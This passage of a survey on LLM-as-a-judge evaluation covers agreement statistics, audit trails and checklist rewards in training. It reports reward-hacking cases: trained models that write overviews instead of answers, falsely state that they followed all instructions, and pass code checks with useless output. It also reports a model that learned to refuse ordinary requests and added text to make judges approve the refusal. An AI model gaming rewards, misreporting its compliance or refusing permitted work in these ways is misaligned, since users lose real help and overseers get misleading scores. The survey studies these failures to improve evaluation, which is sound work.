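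The 200 answers come from a larger collection, for which *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between human experts. The two studies may have calculated kappa differently, but the gap suggests that people can disagree much more on parts of a dataset than its overall kappa indicates. Han and colleagues also explain why correlation is a poor substitute for agreement. A judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1, could have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. Of 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also had a kappa within or above the human range. That range is uncertain because it comes from just three pairs of annotators.

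How a team should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators read a criterion differently, as they might with "partial" for the letter "e", the team can define it more clearly and have them label again. If the disagreement is reasonable, as with the calm tone of a sentence, a single gold label would hide it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that how people give ratings and how researchers combine them can change which judge looks best. For example, someone who must choose one label for calmness may answer "no", but might accept both answers if allowed to mark every defensible one. A judge that answers "yes" would then be counted as wrong only under the first method. If the team keeps each person's labels, readers can see whether a model's score depends on whose standard the team adopts.

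Even when LLM judges agree with each other, their ratings still need to be checked against people's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how thoroughly it had handled each of four legal steps. The LLM judges agreed with each other more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But the judges' ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 (Claude) to 0.33 (GPT-5.5). The students found the most serious weaknesses in the step on whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three kinds of prompt, the LLM judges instead gave their lowest scores to the step on whether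 the restriction had a legitimate aim.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with each other but not a valid substitute for people. The numbers support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Nearly all the students' ratings were 4 or 5, which lowers alpha, and their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. If alpha (0.09) is a fair measure of how reliable one student's ratings are, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect judge's scores could then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 = 0.48. The judges may be better than their correlations suggest, but their agreement with each other isn't evidence of this, because they could share the same biases. The judges and students ranked the three kinds of prompt in the same order, so the judges' averages may be usable for that comparison even if their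 single ratings aren't.

### A minimal audit trail

A score can change because the tested model, the judge or the program around the judge has changed. In an experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the small judge Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, and accuracy on LLMBar rose by 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program recorded a preference for response A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. The researchers had not saved the raw outputs, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable first-round verdicts.

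They propose that every report of an LLM judge's results include at least the following:

| Risk | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scores rest on different examples | number of valid examples and readable verdicts, and the treatment of ties |
| The program misreads outputs | share of outputs it could read, and what it does with the others |
| Position or length affects verdicts | results with the order swapped and with padding added |
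| Several judges make the same errors | correlation between their errors, as well as the number of votes |
| A debate changes verdicts for unknown reasons | raw outputs, whether the program could read them, and the verdict after each round |
| Small differences look meaningful | tests on the same examples, corrected for the number of comparisons, and uncertainty intervals |

This list covers the judging process and doesn't require human labels. Fiedler's checklist adds that a report should state whether its scores are corrected and by which method, how many human labels the correction uses, and whether those labels cover every model in the comparison. The report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals.

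## Do the verdicts stay accurate when models are trained on them?

Most of the audits described so far tested judges on responses from models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Developers now also use verdicts as rewards in training, so the model learns which responses the judge accepts. A judge that passes one faulty response in ten gives somewhat inflated scores, but if a model trains on those verdicts, the faults the judge misses can become more common.

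### From verdicts to rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a checklist into a reward in four steps:

1. The model in training writes 16 responses to one request.
2. A judge, GPT-4o mini, decides which requirements on the request's checklist each response meets.
3. A program combines the verdicts into one number.
4. A training algorithm changes the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

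The reward is the weighted share of requirements met, calculated the same way as TOWER's scores. Essential requirements have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

Suppose a model writes four responses to the letter-e instruction. All are grammatical and two sentences long, but two of them contain an "e". If the three requirements have equal weight, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.67, so training pushes the model to avoid the letter. If the judge misses the "e" in one response, that response also gets a 1 and becomes more likely. If it misses the "e" in both, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

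Training worked best when the judge read the checklist but returned a single rating from 1 to 10. This improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on ratings made without a checklist. GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly, even if they are no better. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence of real improvement because those questions have known answers.

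*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses checklists to judge responses to 130,000 requests from real conversations. Qwen2.5-72B reads several responses to a request and writes a checklist of requirements that covers the ways they could fail. It then scores two new responses from 0 to 100 on each requirement, averaging 25 attempts. Where code can check a requirement exactly, the code's result counts for half of the score. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the response with the higher total, and the share of InFoBench requirements it met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on the same judge's overall scores, without checklists, lowered the share to 76.1%.

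*VerIF* uses code to check the countable requirements and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to check the rest. The reward is the average of two verdicts, one on whether the response meets all the countable requirements and one on whether it meets all the others. After training with this reward, an early version of Tülu 3 met every requirement in 84.5% of IFEval prompts, up from 68.4%.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) first trained the judge on human verdicts about single requirements. This raised the judge's F1 score from 0.52 to 0.73, level with o3-mini. The paper then trained Llama 4 Maverick, rewarding only responses that met every requirement. After this training, the model followed 58.1% of the benchmark's instructions in full, up from 51.4%. When the reward was instead the share of requirements met, the figure was 53.6%.

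Most of these gains were measured on benchmarks that also score responses with checklists or code. The gains show that models can learn to pass such checks, but a model could score just as well by passing them without helping the user.

### More wrong passes

Reward hacking is when a model earns higher rewards without doing its task better. It appeared early in two of these projects. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, some models wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The models trained by He and colleagues added remarks that all instructions had been followed. Both teams added general requirements against such behaviour. He and colleagues report that this solved the problem, but they base this on reading examples rather than on a count.

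In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how a judge's errors grow during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they looked at the requirements that the judge had newly passed. They counted a pass as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

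| Judge in training | Questions | Agreement with the three models before training | New passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last column overstates how often the judges are wrong in general, because new passes are verdicts that have just changed and so include many close calls and random reversals. Before training, wrong passes made up only 10% of GPT-4o mini's medical verdicts. The rise in the column is more informative than its level. The rewards from GPT-4o mini kept increasing until the end of training, but the trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

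The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and throughout training, although GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge. About a third of the wrong passes went to responses that met only part of a requirement, a third to responses that never stated the required point, and a little under a third to responses that made a related point instead. An audit before training can therefore show which kinds of error to look for afterwards, but not how many to expect.

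### High scores from a second judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an independent judge is a good safeguard, with gpt-oss-120b standing in for human raters. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training other models for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout this training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the models' responses to 1,000 requests that were not part of it.

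Nearly all the models ended up scoring about 9 out of 9 with the small judge that trained them. The table shows whether their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the small judge and gpt-oss-120b, measured before the small judge trained any models.

| Judge in training | Agreement | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | no |
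| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with checklists | 0.90 | no |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning it developed itself | 0.86 | no |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | yes |

Judges' agreement before training did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with the same agreement, 0.86, had opposite results.

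The researchers then read about 100 of the responses behind the rising scores. In all of them, a Llama 3.1 8B model had learned to decline ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and to add text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's prompt to warn against this did not help.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses with a baseline model's, this small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and the trick might have worked less well on a judge from another developer. Still, the experiment shows that a high score from a second judge doesn't prove that training went well.

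### Correct code checks on useless answers

Persuasive wording can't change the result of a code check, but the check covers only what was programmed into it. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on requests with added requirements, using only code checks as the reward. In one test, the model had to define four musical forms and use the characters "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, it defined all four but left out the characters. Afterwards, it printed the characters and the four names without definitions, and passed the code check. Another trained model, asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, answered only "config".

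GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well the responses answered the requests. The table gives averages over five training runs that used different models or settings.

| | IFBench score | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Trained on code checks | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| Trained with the correction | 34.6% | 4.6 |

Quality fell in all five runs. When a model failed the code check before training and passed it afterwards, its answers lost 2.05 points on average. Even answers that passed both times lost 1.26 points. A language model gave these ratings, but a person can see without them that "config" explains nothing.

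Released models show the same pattern. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after this stage of training satisfied more requirements but gave worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well, but when the request also required exactly five numbers, it returned little more than the digits 0 to 4.

Their correction, CALIF, adds a bonus for responses that would be plausible answers to the request alone. Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token that the original model gives a response when it sees the request without the added requirements. A bare list of names has a low ℓ, since it is an unlikely reply to someone who wants definitions. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the requirements and once without them, and these two answers set a lower limit ℓ<sub>0</sub> and an upper limit ℓ<sub>1</sub>. If *r*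 is the share of requirements that the code passes, the reward is normally

- *r* if ℓ is below ℓ<sub>0</sub>
- *r* + 0.1 if ℓ is between the limits and *r* is above zero
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ<sub>1</sub>.

The upper limit exists because models can exploit probability too. When the researchers simply rewarded a high ℓ, Qwen3-1.7B produced long, repetitive text, and its quality rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9.

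CALIF kept answers as good as before but achieved only about 43% of the gain on IFBench. Some of the missing gain was presumably worthless. On three benchmarks with broader checklists, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on code checks alone beat them in only 14.

### Do specific requirements and mixed checks prevent this?

A supporter of checklist rewards could reply that the worst failures come from judging too vaguely or with only one kind of check. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* offers some evidence for this in an example where a user wants a greeting translated into Spanish. One response is correct and the other is gibberish in several languages. The judge gave both 100 points overall, and a program that tested for Spanish passed both. When the judge used the checklist instead, it gave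 the correct translation 95 and the gibberish 0.

*VerIF* compared rewards more systematically. Both columns show the share of instructions that the model followed in full.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code, for countable requirements only | 74.7% | 59% |
| Judge, for all other requirements only | 76.2% | 73% |
| Judge for everything | 81.7% | 70% |
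| Code and judge, each for its own type | 84.5% | 72% |

Code alone made the model worse on CFBench, where many requirements are not countable. The mixed reward was best on IFEval and close to the best on CFBench. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also cites work in which mixing checkable and checklist rewards did better than either alone. But in the checklist study, adding code made the untuned version of Qwen2.5-7B worse on the same benchmark where it helped the version that could already follow instructions.

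The evidence for using specific requirements is weaker. Checklists raised the agreement of Liu, Yu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge but did not stop the reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that checklists a language model writes directly from a request can give poor responses full reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a good judge with a detailed checklist can miss flaws in a model's answers. They compared answers to medical questions before and after training with gpt-oss-120b. Three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the checklists, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer-winded.

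The checklists explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to items that rewarded a response for containing something, and under 9% to items that rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Checklist writers can easily list what a medical answer should mention, but they can't list every way it could mislead or ramble. Adding more items about what to mention rewards a model for including more without discouraging it from including too much.

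A stronger judge helped more than anything else in that study. On a 7-point scale, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and by 2.26 with GPT-4o mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. These ratings also come from language models, and each training run was done only once, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

### Auditing again after training

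*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random errors in the verdicts average out, but a model can learn to produce whatever the judge is biased towards. An audit before training measures this bias on responses that training has not yet changed, so the error rates it found become outdated as the model learns.

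If a judge becomes less accurate on a model's responses after training, correcting its scores with the old error rates can hide the change. Suppose an audit before training finds that the judge passes 95% of the requirements the model meets and 10% of those it doesn't, and that the model meets 55%. After training, the model meets 60%, but the judge now passes 30% of the unmet requirements, so it passes 69% overall. Correcting this score with the old rates also gives about 69%, so the model seems to have gained about 14 points when it has gained 5.

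The human labels therefore have to come from the trained model's own responses, and a team needs new labels after every substantial round of training. Annotators should check a random sample of the judge's passing verdicts, which would expose errors like GPT-4o mini's. They should also rate some whole responses without seeing the checklist. Only these ratings would expose the rambling medical answers and the missing definitions, because the verdicts on single requirements were mostly right in those cases. Whole-response ratings are also needed alongside code checks, which can stay perfectly accurate while the answers get worse.

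Automatic signals can help a team decide when to do this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family score responses every 20 training steps, and tracks the share of requirements that the training judge passes and the stronger one rejects. A stricter judge adds a constant amount to this share, so the warning sign is a rising share. Mahmoud and colleagues use a signal that needs no judge. They have the model write responses with the checklist in view, then measure the probability it assigns to those responses when given only the request. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three strong models' scores, but it presumably can't reveal faults in the checklist itself.

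A steady gap between two judges' scores doesn't prove that their verdicts are still accurate either. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, both judges' scores rose together, and the researchers discovered the useless answers by reading them.
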